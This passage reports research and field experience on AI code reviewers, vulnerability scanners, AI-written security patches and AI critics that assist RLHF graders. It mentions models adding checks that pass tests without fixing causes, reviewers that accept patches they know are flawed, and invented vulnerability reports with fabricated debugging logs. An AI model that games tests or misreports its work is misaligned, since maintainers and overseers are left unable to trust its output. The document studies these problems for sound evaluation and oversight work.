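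Stoakes (2026) answered that 22 out of 35 is about 63%, and that this figure counts every review with *at least one* correct comment. In his experience, only about 50% of individual comments had any validity.

Both can be right. If each comment has a chance p of being valid, and the comments are independent, the chance that a review with k comments has at least one valid comment is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

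If p is 0.5, the chance that a review contains something valid is 50% with one comment, 75% with two and 94% with four. The real average is probably a little over two comments per review. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a Microsoft employee who writes as bexelbie extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches, or about 2.3 per review. If every review had that many, roughly 80% would contain something valid. This estimate falls between the two figures from Morton's data, which are 63% if every missing reply counts as a failure and 92% if only the clear replies count.

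The figure per review helps people decide whether to open a review at all, and by that measure Morton has a strong case. But his rule required people to answer every comment, and the figure per comment better reflects how much work that takes. At 50%, the author has to investigate one useless comment for every useful one, and Stoakes said that many were so complicated that only an expert could judge them.

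Morton had said that a hit rate of 50% would be "plenty high enough" to justify the time. By the break-even formula for imperfect aids, this implies that the harm from a bad comment is no greater than the benefit of a good one. That standard is much looser than Coverity's or Google's, but it is defensible for a kernel because a missed bug can reach an enormous number of machines. But Stoakes and the other sub-maintainers would do most of the checking, and Stoakes objected that no one had asked them.

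Gushchin (2026) described a choice between a system that finds more bugs but makes more noise and one that misses more bugs but is nearly always right. In signal detection terms, he was offering to move Sashiko's criterion, the threshold at which it reports a bug. He thought it unreasonable to make people address everything a language model raises, but reasonable to make them address critical and high-severity concerns. Stoakes similarly proposed that sub-maintainers use Sashiko as a tool and look mainly at serious findings, provided that checking them did not take too long.

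Stoakes also raised an objection that a stricter criterion would not resolve. He argued that human reviewers who stay with a project learn what matters and earn trust, whereas Sashiko can produce comments without limit. A second run on the same patch may produce new comments, so an author who has to address every one may never finish.

In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, the kernel developer pbonzini (2026) said that most developers he had talked to thought the false-positive rate acceptable. He noted that human reviewers also raise points that turn out to be wrong, but people call those questions.

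### When a false comment changes the code

Morton's count has the same weakness as the fix rates at Google and Facebook, because it treats any change an author makes as a success. An author who changed correct code to satisfy a mistaken comment would be one of the 22. The opposite measure, which counts a substantial comment as a false positive if it leads to no change in the code, has problems too. In a follow-up, bexelbie (2026) first used this definition, which is much like Google's "effective false positive", and then decided that it isn't what the term means in code review.

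Stoakes worried that new engineers in particular might keep revising their patches to match wrong comments until a human reviewer told them to stop. The LWN reader iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, argued that if Sashiko catches half the bugs but its other comments lead developers to add twice as many, the code gets worse.

Whether Sashiko's false comments cause as many bugs as its valid ones prevent depends on how many of the valid comments concern real bugs. Suppose Sashiko makes 100 comments and 50 are false. If each of the 50 valid comments prevented a bug, the false ones would cancel the benefit only if every one of them led to a new bug, which is hard to believe. But if 40 of the valid comments were about wording or style, only ten would prevent a bug, and one new bug for every five false comments would cancel that benefit. No one seems to have measured how often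 false comments lead to new bugs. Another LWN reader replied that the worry was overblown, since he had yet to see Sashiko state firmly that something was a bug and be wrong.

A comment about a real bug can also mislead. The developer calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, wrote that the first time he used Sashiko, it correctly identified an obvious case he should have caught himself, but also proposed some confusing solutions, "which I allowed to confuse me". He thought he was quickly getting better at using such tools. He also found that having to reject false comments was often a good way to learn, though he acknowledged that someone with a deadline might disagree.

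Some correct comments reach the wrong person. In bexelbie's analysis, about 9% of the findings concerned older bugs in the surrounding code, which the patch's author had not written. These findings were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. The shares are approximate because bexelbie identified the findings by phrases such as "not introduced by this patch", and did not check whether they were correct. A patch's author may not know enough about an older bug to fix it safely. Facebook's programmers gave a similar reason for ignoring warnings about old code.

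### How curl's reports became accurate and too numerous

Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl for almost thirty years, used to complain that many AI reports were invented. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he examines one that blamed a nonexistent function, described a crash that did not happen, and included a fabricated record of a debugging session. A report like that doesn't help maintainers locate a problem. The time spent on such reports wore the team down, and on 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for security reports.

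Better findings had already begun to arrive. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl team a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg says the list led to about 50 fixes, even though the team already ran Coverity and several other tools and dealt with every warning they produced. The rest of the list included some false alarms, but also many issues too small to bother with. By mid-October the team had worked through 809 issues from ZeroPath and another AI company, Aisle. The team confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 17 October 2025.

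One finding pointed to the right location but gave a misleading diagnosis. A comment above a function said that callers could leave out one of its arguments. The AI reported that the program would crash if a caller did so, because the code always wrote to that argument. The argument was never meant to be optional, so the team corrected the comment instead of adding a check to the code, the natural remedy for the reported crash.

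Around March 2026, the invented reports gave way to what Stenberg, in *curl up 2026 summary*, calls "high quality chaos". Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes him as saying that by May curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For a stretch in October it got about ten a day, and Stenberg's letter of 24 October 2026 says he spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. At the time, the project had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

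In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that false reports had been practically gone since the spring. People who dislike AI kept advising him to ignore everything it produced. He replied that the reports were typically accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI had found it would leave curl's users exposed.

### The work that a true report creates

According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer. A maintainer can dismiss an invented report after finding that the function it describes does not exist, but has to understand a plausible one first. At three hours each, ten reports a day would occupy nearly four people full-time. He also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing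 them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting any fixes.

Maintainers spend much of their assessment deciding whether a bug is also a vulnerability. Stenberg says AI is great at finding bugs but weak at understanding their security context, and that the reports are "often wrong about security" even when they are technically correct. He adds that human reporters have trouble making this distinction too.

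Treating a bug as a vulnerability creates much more work than fixing it as an ordinary bug. The team has to register it in a public database, work out which versions it affects and publish a security advisory, and then everyone who uses curl has to decide whether to update urgently. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains of reports about strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. These bugs exist, but treating them as vulnerabilities adds this work without protecting anyone.

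A November 2026 scan of curl shows how much accuracy can differ between the parts of a finding. curl had signed up for OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important open-source projects for security problems, and on 5 November the service sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
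| Real problem, but "just a bug" | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The findings located a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) but correctly called it a vulnerability in only five (11%). The share that were just bugs was 80%, compared with about 43% of the reports that curl received earlier in 2026. Stenberg concluded that the findings were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

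Some of the disagreement arises because the curl team had recently tightened its criterion for even a low-severity vulnerability. It might have accepted more of the 45 findings a year earlier. The scanner had rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium, and the team lowered the medium rating to low.

The completely wrong finding is the most worrying of the 45. Its suggested change would have replaced a safe method with an unsafe one, creating the vulnerability it reported. A maintainer who had just confirmed dozens of problems from the same source could easily have accepted the change.

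After seeing the 45, Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Yet the same scanner had already found one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in years. Under conditions that are very hard to meet, it could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg writes on his blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, that the team confirmed the vulnerability within hours in September and shortened its release schedule by two weeks to get the fix out. A project that stopped reading the scanner's reports because most were trivial could miss another serious vulnerability.

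### Whether maintainers need fixes or fewer reports

Torvalds's request for patches suggests that writing the fix is the bottleneck, but Stenberg says in his slides that the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem, even though security reports rarely contain one. If so, a patch saves curl's maintainers little work compared with a short explanation and a *reproducer*, a small program or set of steps that makes the bug happen. Stenberg says AI is now good at producing reproducers, but makes the explanation hard to find in hundreds of lines of text.

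Even quick fixes take time when there are many of them. Many of the 45 OSS-Scanner findings came with patches, and a few of those were almost exactly what the team needed. More often, someone had to work through the long report and write the fix. Almost two weeks after the email arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unresolved.

More patches from outside would not necessarily help. In his October letter, Stenberg describes a steep rise in code changes made with AI. He says their quality was uneven and some contributors did not seem to understand the long explanations they submitted with them. Curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they used AI. A fix that looks correct may also be incomplete. Stenberg writes that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers use AI tools to look for similar mistakes nearby and for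 gaps in the fixes.

Curl's new procedure separates diagnosing a problem from fixing it. Since 26 October, people have had to file all but the most serious reports publicly. Each report starts with a label showing that the team hasn't assessed it yet, and anyone can comment on whether it describes a vulnerability and how severe it is. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but hopes to spread it among more people. But attackers can now read about minor vulnerabilities before users have the fix.

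He has only praise for Aisle, which has used AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group. Aisle has skilled people check what the tools find, and its employees have written several dozen of the changes to curl. That saves the maintainers much of the work, but few of the people who send AI reports could do the same, and it works only as long as a company is willing to pay for it.

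## AI code reviews and security patches scored for location and repair

The curl team could judge 45 findings by hand because its members know the code. Researchers who score thousands of AI reviews and patches must rely on tests, answer keys and other AI models, all of which are sometimes wrong. Their results suggest that AI nearly always finds a bug planted in a short program and usually repairs it, but often fails to repair complicated security holes completely. The measured failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a repair. In one dispute over AI security patches, one side put the success rate at 26% and the other at 86%.

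### Short programs with a planted bug

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models from six companies judge whether short Python and Java functions met a written requirement. The functions came in pairs, one correct and one with a planted bug. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and a longer one also asked for an explanation and a fix.

In one review, Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the call for 35 and 21 to a call for 14 and 21, and showed that the next call would repeat those numbers. The fix swapped the order of the numbers in that call. The function then correctly returned 7 and passed its tests.

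With the longer prompt, the models correctly rejected a buggy program 3,643 times. The explanation identified the planted bug in 99.5% of these reviews, and the fix passed the task's tests in 93.1%. On the two strongest test suites, only 85.1% of the fixes passed. The difference was largest in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, where 98.0% of fixes passed on exercises with only their three original checks and 68.0% passed on those with an extended suite. The two groups contained different exercises, so difficulty may explain part of the difference, but some bad fixes probably passed the three checks.

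Two other AI models judged whether the reviews located the bugs correctly. For each review, the judge was given the requirement, both versions of the program, the lines that differed and the explanation without its code. Farrag tested the judges with 30 explanations rewritten to point to a correct line in the same program, and they caught all 30. No person checked their scores, but 99.5% is plausible because the functions are short and have few lines to choose from.

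Scores were much lower on a stricter test. Jin and Chen, whose study Farrag was replicating, checked whether models assigned each bug to the right category, and agreement ranged from 38% to 75%. Those models were older, but it is also harder to classify a mistake than to point to the bad line.

### Bugs in the programs labelled correct

Asking for an explanation and a fix made the models reject more of the programs labelled correct, from 10.6% with the short prompt to 16.0% with the longer one. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt. The two rejection rates had averaged 41.9% and 60.7% for Jin and Chen's models. Farrag's models averaged 14.9% and 20.3% when scored in the same way on the same programs.

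Some of those labels were wrong. Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests available and found that Jin and Chen's code for checking the MBPP programs never ran the checks it defined, so every program that loaded had passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 tasks, so a single wrong label could count against a model several times.

The 10.6% and 16.0% come from the programs that passed this audit, but the audit had missed many bugs. Farrag rechecked every passing program that at least one model had rejected, looking for a valid input that would make it fail. Of the 424 programs that had passed, 79 turned out to be defective. One was meant to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

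After Farrag corrected the labels, the false rejection rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%, which means many of the apparent false alarms had been correct. The new rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs, and some accepted ones may have bugs nobody has found.

If 10 of every 100 submitted programs are buggy, the longer prompt produces about two more false alarms and about nine fixes that pass the tests. About a third of the rejected programs would still be correct. When a model rejected a program with no known defect, 28.9% of its fixes failed the tests or did not run, though this figure comes from only 121 fixes. Someone who applied every fix without testing it would therefore repair about nine programs and break one or two working ones, whereas a false alarm without a fix would only waste their time.

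Testing the fix does not show whether the original program had a bug, because the original might have passed the same tests. Farrag gave 300 of the programs to a coding agent that ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and could execute code. In 168 reviews the agent ran only its own rewrite of the program, and it ran the program as submitted in just one. It caught every buggy program but also rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

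### Security holes that need several edits

Real security holes are harder to repair than planted bugs, partly because the flaw can be in several places at once. The password-manager company 1Password describes an experiment in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Its research team asked two leading models of mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, to patch six known holes in software that included the Linux kernel and the Chrome browser. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain that they chose holes disclosed between late March and mid-May 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The developers' own fix for each hole changed several files, functions or code paths.

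The team generated 6,480 patches with different prompts and tools, and excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the vulnerability and made no mistaken change to the program's behaviour.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the hole and preserved the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
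| Closed the hole but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the hole open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The models often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, could pass a user's text to a component that evaluated it unsafely. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters before the text reached that component. This may stop the example attack, but another input could still get through. The right fix is to replace the component with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that counted as fixing the vulnerability had a weakness of this kind.

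A patch like this narrowly misses the problem's location, and a patch that closes one of two vulnerable paths covers half of it. The experiment did not score location separately, so it cannot show how many of the failures began with an incomplete search.

A wrong remedy can mislead a model as well as a person. The technology writer 山下 (2026) reports in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* that 24.7% of patches succeeded when the prompt suggested no fix, and 7.4% when it suggested a plausible but wrong one. Models sometimes followed the prompt even when their own tools returned information that contradicted it.

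It is less clear how much correct advice helps. 1Password reports a 31% success rate when the models had only correct information and guidance. A hostile review, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), quotes the paper's original August version as giving 65.0% for correct guidance. 1Password revised its account in October, and the two figures may cover different prompts. Both sources give about 15% for wrong guidance.

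In the paper, the 1Password researchers also argue that AI patches for such holes may not save anyone work, because a person who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. Wheeler quotes this passage in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. The claim is the researchers' opinion, since they did not time anyone.

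### Trail of Bits's reply

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a reply calling the benchmark misleading. According to Wheeler, the company objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix, that some prohibited testing, and that the researchers had used the default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task, excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the developers' fix. The company itself calls this figure far too generous as a measure of repair.

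The criticism of the prompts is fair. The 26.0% figure is an average over good and bad prompts, so it depends on how many of each the researchers wrote and does not describe ordinary use, though it is useful to know what models do with bad advice. Prohibiting tests probably lowered the results too. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs in which telling the AI how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

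The settings are harder to judge because many programmers never change the defaults. 1Password says it was simulating the constraints developers plausibly face, but acknowledges that its choices may have limited the models.

Hussain (2026) says in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project whose patches the 1Password paper had criticised, and that all three of the paper's authors had last worked at Trail of Bits. Hussain, who once worked there too, also criticises the paper, mainly for ignoring earlier research.

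Problems with the grading also make the 26.0% look too high. Claude and ChatGPT graded the patches, including their own, and flyingpenguin reports that their grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. The answer key was also wrong for the Linux hole, because it included only the kernel developers' first fix, which contained a small counting error that they corrected in their next change. Of 783 patches for this hole, 248 repeated the error, and the graders noticed it in 24 of those.

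Farrag's faulty labels made the models look worse than they were, while this one made them look better. So Trail of Bits may be right that the models could do better with other prompts and settings, even if some of the patches 1Password counted as successes were flawed.

### Why blocking one exploit is only an upper bound

At most 86% of Trail of Bits's 3,067 patches are complete repairs, because a complete repair must block the supplied exploit. The share could be much lower, because a patch can pass this kind of test, as the restaurant's bad patch would, and still leave another attack path open, reject valid input or add a new vulnerability.

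The Northwestern researchers measured the difference by also running the tests that each project's maintainers wrote for their own fix. Patches from the newest of the three Claude models they tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. For a bug in the programming language PHP, two patches passed PHP's existing tests. One corrected the logic, while the other raised an error whenever the input looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

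The table compares these results with those of two other tests of AI patching. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) used 63 vulnerabilities chosen for variety instead of difficulty. PatchBench, which Wheeler describes, used 213 tasks in C and C++ and included measures to stop models from relying on memorised fixes.

| Material | What counted as success | Result |
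|---|---|---|
| Short functions (Farrag) | Passes the task's tests | 93.1% |
| Short functions, strongest tests (Farrag) | Passes the task's tests | 85.1% |
| 63 varied vulnerabilities (Team Atlanta) | Correct fix, best setup | about 71% |
| 112 real bugs (Northwestern) | Stops the crash | about 90% |
| 112 real bugs (Northwestern) | Passes the maintainers' tests | about 61% |
| 213 C and C++ tasks (PatchBench) | Removes the flaw and preserves function, best agent | 59% |
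| Complex holes (Trail of Bits's count) | Blocks the supplied exploit | 86% |
| Complex holes (1Password) | Closes every known path and preserves behaviour | 26.0% |

The models and prompts differ from row to row, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, harder material and stricter scoring both seem to lower the results a lot. A tool advertised as having a 90% repair rate may fully repair only 60% of bugs, or fewer if the bugs are complicated.

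### Reviewers that name the defect and accept the patch

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested whether AI reviewers could catch bad patches that tests miss. They used 90 AI-written patches for Django, the website framework. All 90 had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

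| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

If a hit means rejecting a wrong patch, Opus's d′ rose from about 1.1 at low effort to 1.7 at high effort, and its criterion fell from 1.0 to 0.7. It became better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, but still needed strong evidence to reject a patch. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, 91% of the patches Opus accepted at high effort would be correct, compared with 83% of all incoming patches.

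The models often named the defect in a wrong patch and accepted the patch anyway. The researchers had other AI models read the comments in the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. In 111 of them, the reviewer named the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it named part of the defect. Across all 495 reviews of wrong patches, the reviewer named the defect in 52%, but both named it and rejected the patch in only 29%.

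An overseer who read only the verdicts would miss those 111 warnings, but reading every comment might be tedious. The researchers did not examine the comments on correct patches that the models accepted, so the number of harmless remarks among them is unknown.

Some of the acceptances may also have been reasonable. The stronger tests came from SWE-ABS, a project by other researchers, who generated them from Django's official fixes. Such tests can check for behaviour that the original bug report didn't require. An AI model judged that this had happened for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the other 23, which is still about a third, but the sample is small and no person checked the model's judgements.

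A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. In 36 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, the reviewer named something other than the known defect. Some of these objections were probably about real problems that the tests did not cover. Others may have been about code that had nothing wrong with it.

### A suspect line compared with a fresh attempt

In all of these experiments, the AI was given a program to repair. If the program is short, the AI could also rewrite it from scratch, and a test of whether locations help should include that option. A repair at the suspected line might succeed because the line was right, because the edit was small, or just because the model had another try. Jha (2026) used a placebo to separate these explanations in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*

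Jha took short programs that three mid-sized models had written and that failed their tests. For each program, the model then had 16 attempts under each of three conditions:

- It wrote a new program from the original problem, without seeing the failed one.
- It rewrote only the most suspicious lines.
- It rewrote the same number of lines at a random place elsewhere in the program, which served as the placebo.

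To find the suspicious lines, Jha used the Ochiai formula, which resembles the Tarantula score:

s = f / √(N × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the line, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and N is the total number of failing tests. In the restaurant's booking program, the line that removes a cancelled guest would score 0.71 and the faulty division 0.50, so Ochiai would rank them in the same order as Tarantula.

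The location probably helped a little. Of 177 failed programs, 11 were repaired only at the suspicious lines and one only at the random lines. The difference was not statistically significant for any single model, and Jha calls it suggestive.

Fresh attempts did far better than either kind of edit. About 10% of fresh attempts worked, compared with 4.4% of the edits. For 40 programs only a fresh attempt succeeded, and for three only an edit at the suspicious lines did. Edits are much shorter, but even 16 edits per program solved fewer programs (6.8%) than one fresh attempt.

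The most likely reason is that the models repeated themselves. In 48.9% of the edits, they reproduced exactly the text that Jha had removed. The surrounding code may have led them to the same mistake, whereas a fresh attempt could take another approach.

Tests often failed to locate the fault. Of the 488 failed programs in the study, 212 passed every test that a user would have had. Those tests identified usable suspicious lines in only 44 programs (9.0%). Jha raised that number to 177 by adding hidden tests, which no one would have in practice.

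These results do not carry over to large programs such as the Linux kernel, which are too big to rewrite for the sake of one fix. Jha cites a study of repairs to whole code bases in which the success rate rose from 44.7% with no location to about 49% with files that a tool predicted, and to 52.4% with the correct files. The models in Jha's experiment also got only a location, with no explanation of the bug. But asking the AI to rewrite a short function from scratch may take less work and be more effective than asking it to repair a suspect line.

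### A scoring sheet for findings

Anyone testing an AI reviewer on their own code can avoid some of these problems by scoring each part of a finding separately. The sheet below uses the restaurant's bug as an example.

| Part | What to record | The restaurant's bug |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Which of the faulty places the tool found, and whether by file, function or line | Found the only faulty line |
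| Diagnosis | Right, partly right or wrong | Partly right: the program divided by zero, but the form was not to blame |
| Reported failure | Whether the patch stops it | Yes |
| Related cases | Whether the patch handles other routes to the same fault | Not tested |
| Other behaviour | Whether the patch changes anything it should not | Yes: the organiser gets a bill for a cancelled dinner |
| Verdict | What the tool advised, apart from its reasons | Apply the patch |
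| Answer key | Who decided what was right, and any later correction | The programmer who made the correct repair |

The location score should be based on the fault itself, because the developers' patch is only one way to repair it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave four coding agents 404 bugs that each needed edits in several places. The best agent's patches passed all the tests for 92.8% of the bugs, but no agent edited all the developer-changed files for more than 75.3% of the bugs. So the best agent passed the tests on at least 17% of the bugs without editing all of those files. Those patches may include good alternative repairs as well as incomplete ones that the tests did not catch.

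The sheet needs at least two kinds of test for the repair. The benchmark in *cve bench* runs hidden security tests, all of which a patch must pass, and then runs the project's existing tests to see whether the patch broke anything else. When a patch fails, someone should check that the test is fair before marking the patch wrong. In the Northwestern study, one agent wrote a correct fix and its own test, and the benchmark failed the fix because the agent's test clashed with the maintainers' test file.

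The sheet gives three rates that a single success score would hide: the share of findings that locate a real fault and, among those, the share that explain it correctly and the share that repair it fully. A correct verdict earns no credit for location if the tool blamed a sound line. LROC and FROC apply the same principle to medical images. The sheet should also include some programs without known faults, because otherwise it will not show false alarms or harmful edits to working code.

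Filling in every row takes an expert who understands the code, so a team with hundreds of findings could do it for a random sample of them. The sample should include findings that the team dismissed and patches that passed every test, since both can hide mistakes.

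## AI critics that help people grade AI answers

Checking a sample of findings by hand is enough to test a tool, but AI companies need people to grade very large numbers of answers, because they train models partly on those grades. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the company trains the original model to write answers that the second model scores highly. If graders keep overlooking a kind of mistake, the original model can learn to make it, since answers that contain it still earn good scores.

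Some researchers give graders a *critique*, a list of possible flaws written by an AI model. The grader, who is the overseer here, may not notice that a summary gets one date wrong, but can check the date in seconds once a critique points to it. Each item in a critique is a finding with a location and a diagnosis, and sometimes a remedy.

### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked graders to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of longer texts. A model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest, either honestly or with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Half the time, graders also saw up to eight critiques from the same model and could copy any they agreed with into their list.

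Graders listed about 50% more flaws when they had AI critiques. With that help, they criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The misleading summaries help test whether the lists were longer just because graders accepted bad critiques, since their authors knew which flaw they had planted. Graders found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The authors judged 71% of the listed flaws valid with critiques and 73% without, so the lists grew without becoming much less accurate. With critiques, the average number of valid flaws listed per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

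Only the people who had written the summaries judged validity. The task was also fairly easy, taking about ten minutes at most, so the experiment provides little evidence about answers that a grader would struggle to understand.

### CriticGPT and the people who worked with it

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to review short programs written by ChatGPT. They tested it on two kinds of bugs. Contractors inserted the first kind by hand, described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an AI critic sometimes missed it. The second kind were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier grader had noticed. These were more realistic than the inserted bugs but easier for people to find.

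CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On the natural bugs, other contractors compared reviews without knowing who had written them and preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time.

In a third arrangement, a contractor started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them, or add new ones. The table compares the three arrangements on natural bugs.

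| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The person helped mainly by removing bad comments, but this did not always work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that graders sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing invented bugs, and McAleese and colleagues call CriticGPT's rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints "still quite high".

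In one example, CriticGPT identified the problem correctly but proposed an incomplete remedy. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called /safedir, but it only checked that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly commented that someone could get around this with a similarly named folder, such as /safedir2, or with a symbolic link, which redirects to a file elsewhere. It recommended Python's `commonpath` function "or a more robust method". But `commonpath` only compares the text of the paths, so it would reject /safedir2 but still let a symbolic link inside /safedir lead out of the folder.

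A programmer who made the suggested change would close only one of the two holes. A grader could ignore the suggestion, because they need only the problem's location and diagnosis to lower the answer's score. Unlike most other uses of AI findings, grading rarely requires a remedy.

### Trading more bugs found for more bugs invented

McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT's reviews longer or shorter without retraining it. Each review consists of passages quoted from the answer, with a comment after each. The method, *Force Sampling Beam Search*, works as follows:

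1. The program makes CriticGPT start by quoting a passage, so that it has to comment on something, and generates four versions of the review.
2. A scoring model, trained on contractors' ratings of earlier reviews, scores the four versions. The program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes CriticGPT add another quotation and comment to each of the two, in four versions each, and keeps the best two of the eight.
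4. It does this twice more, which brings the total to 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 reviews.
5. From all 28, it picks the review with the highest value of

score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one review has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4 because some of the extra comments look doubtful. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short review scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. The long review is more likely to include the real bug, but also an invented one. The researchers tried four bonus sizes, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages.

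Raising the bonus lets more doubtful comments reach the grader, but it doesn't make the critic any better at telling bad code from good, because the bonus is applied only after the 28 reviews have been written and scored. In signal detection terms, it loosens the criterion and leaves d′ unchanged. This description is approximate because the contractors rated whole reviews instead of individual lines, so an exact d′ can't be calculated.

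Other changes did improve the critic's ability to tell real bugs from invented ones. Without the search, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and invented fewer bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Pairing the critic with a person also gave a better balance between finding real bugs and inventing false ones than the critic alone achieved at any setting of the bonus.

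McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data. The best setting probably depends on who receives the comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that comments on programmers' proposed changes. They accept many false alarms from automatic checks during training, but chose a stricter criterion for comments that people read, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. When the reviewer could see the whole code base and run programs, it caught more of the serious problems and also raised fewer false alarms.

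### Whether critiques make people more accurate

McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people judge code correctly, not just whether people prefer them. Contractors were given two solutions to a hard programming competition problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the tests, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference, apparently because it could not find the bugs either.

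Later experiments tested the effect of wrong AI arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then discuss them with GPT-4o, which argued for the right answer about half the time and the wrong one otherwise. An argument for one answer works much like a critique of the other. The table combines the results for people who initially agreed with GPT-4o and people who initially disagreed.

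| GPT-4o argued for | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

Only 49.3% of people who started with the right answer kept it after being given an argument against it. Good and bad arguments had about equally large effects, so an adviser that was right a little more than half the time would help on average.

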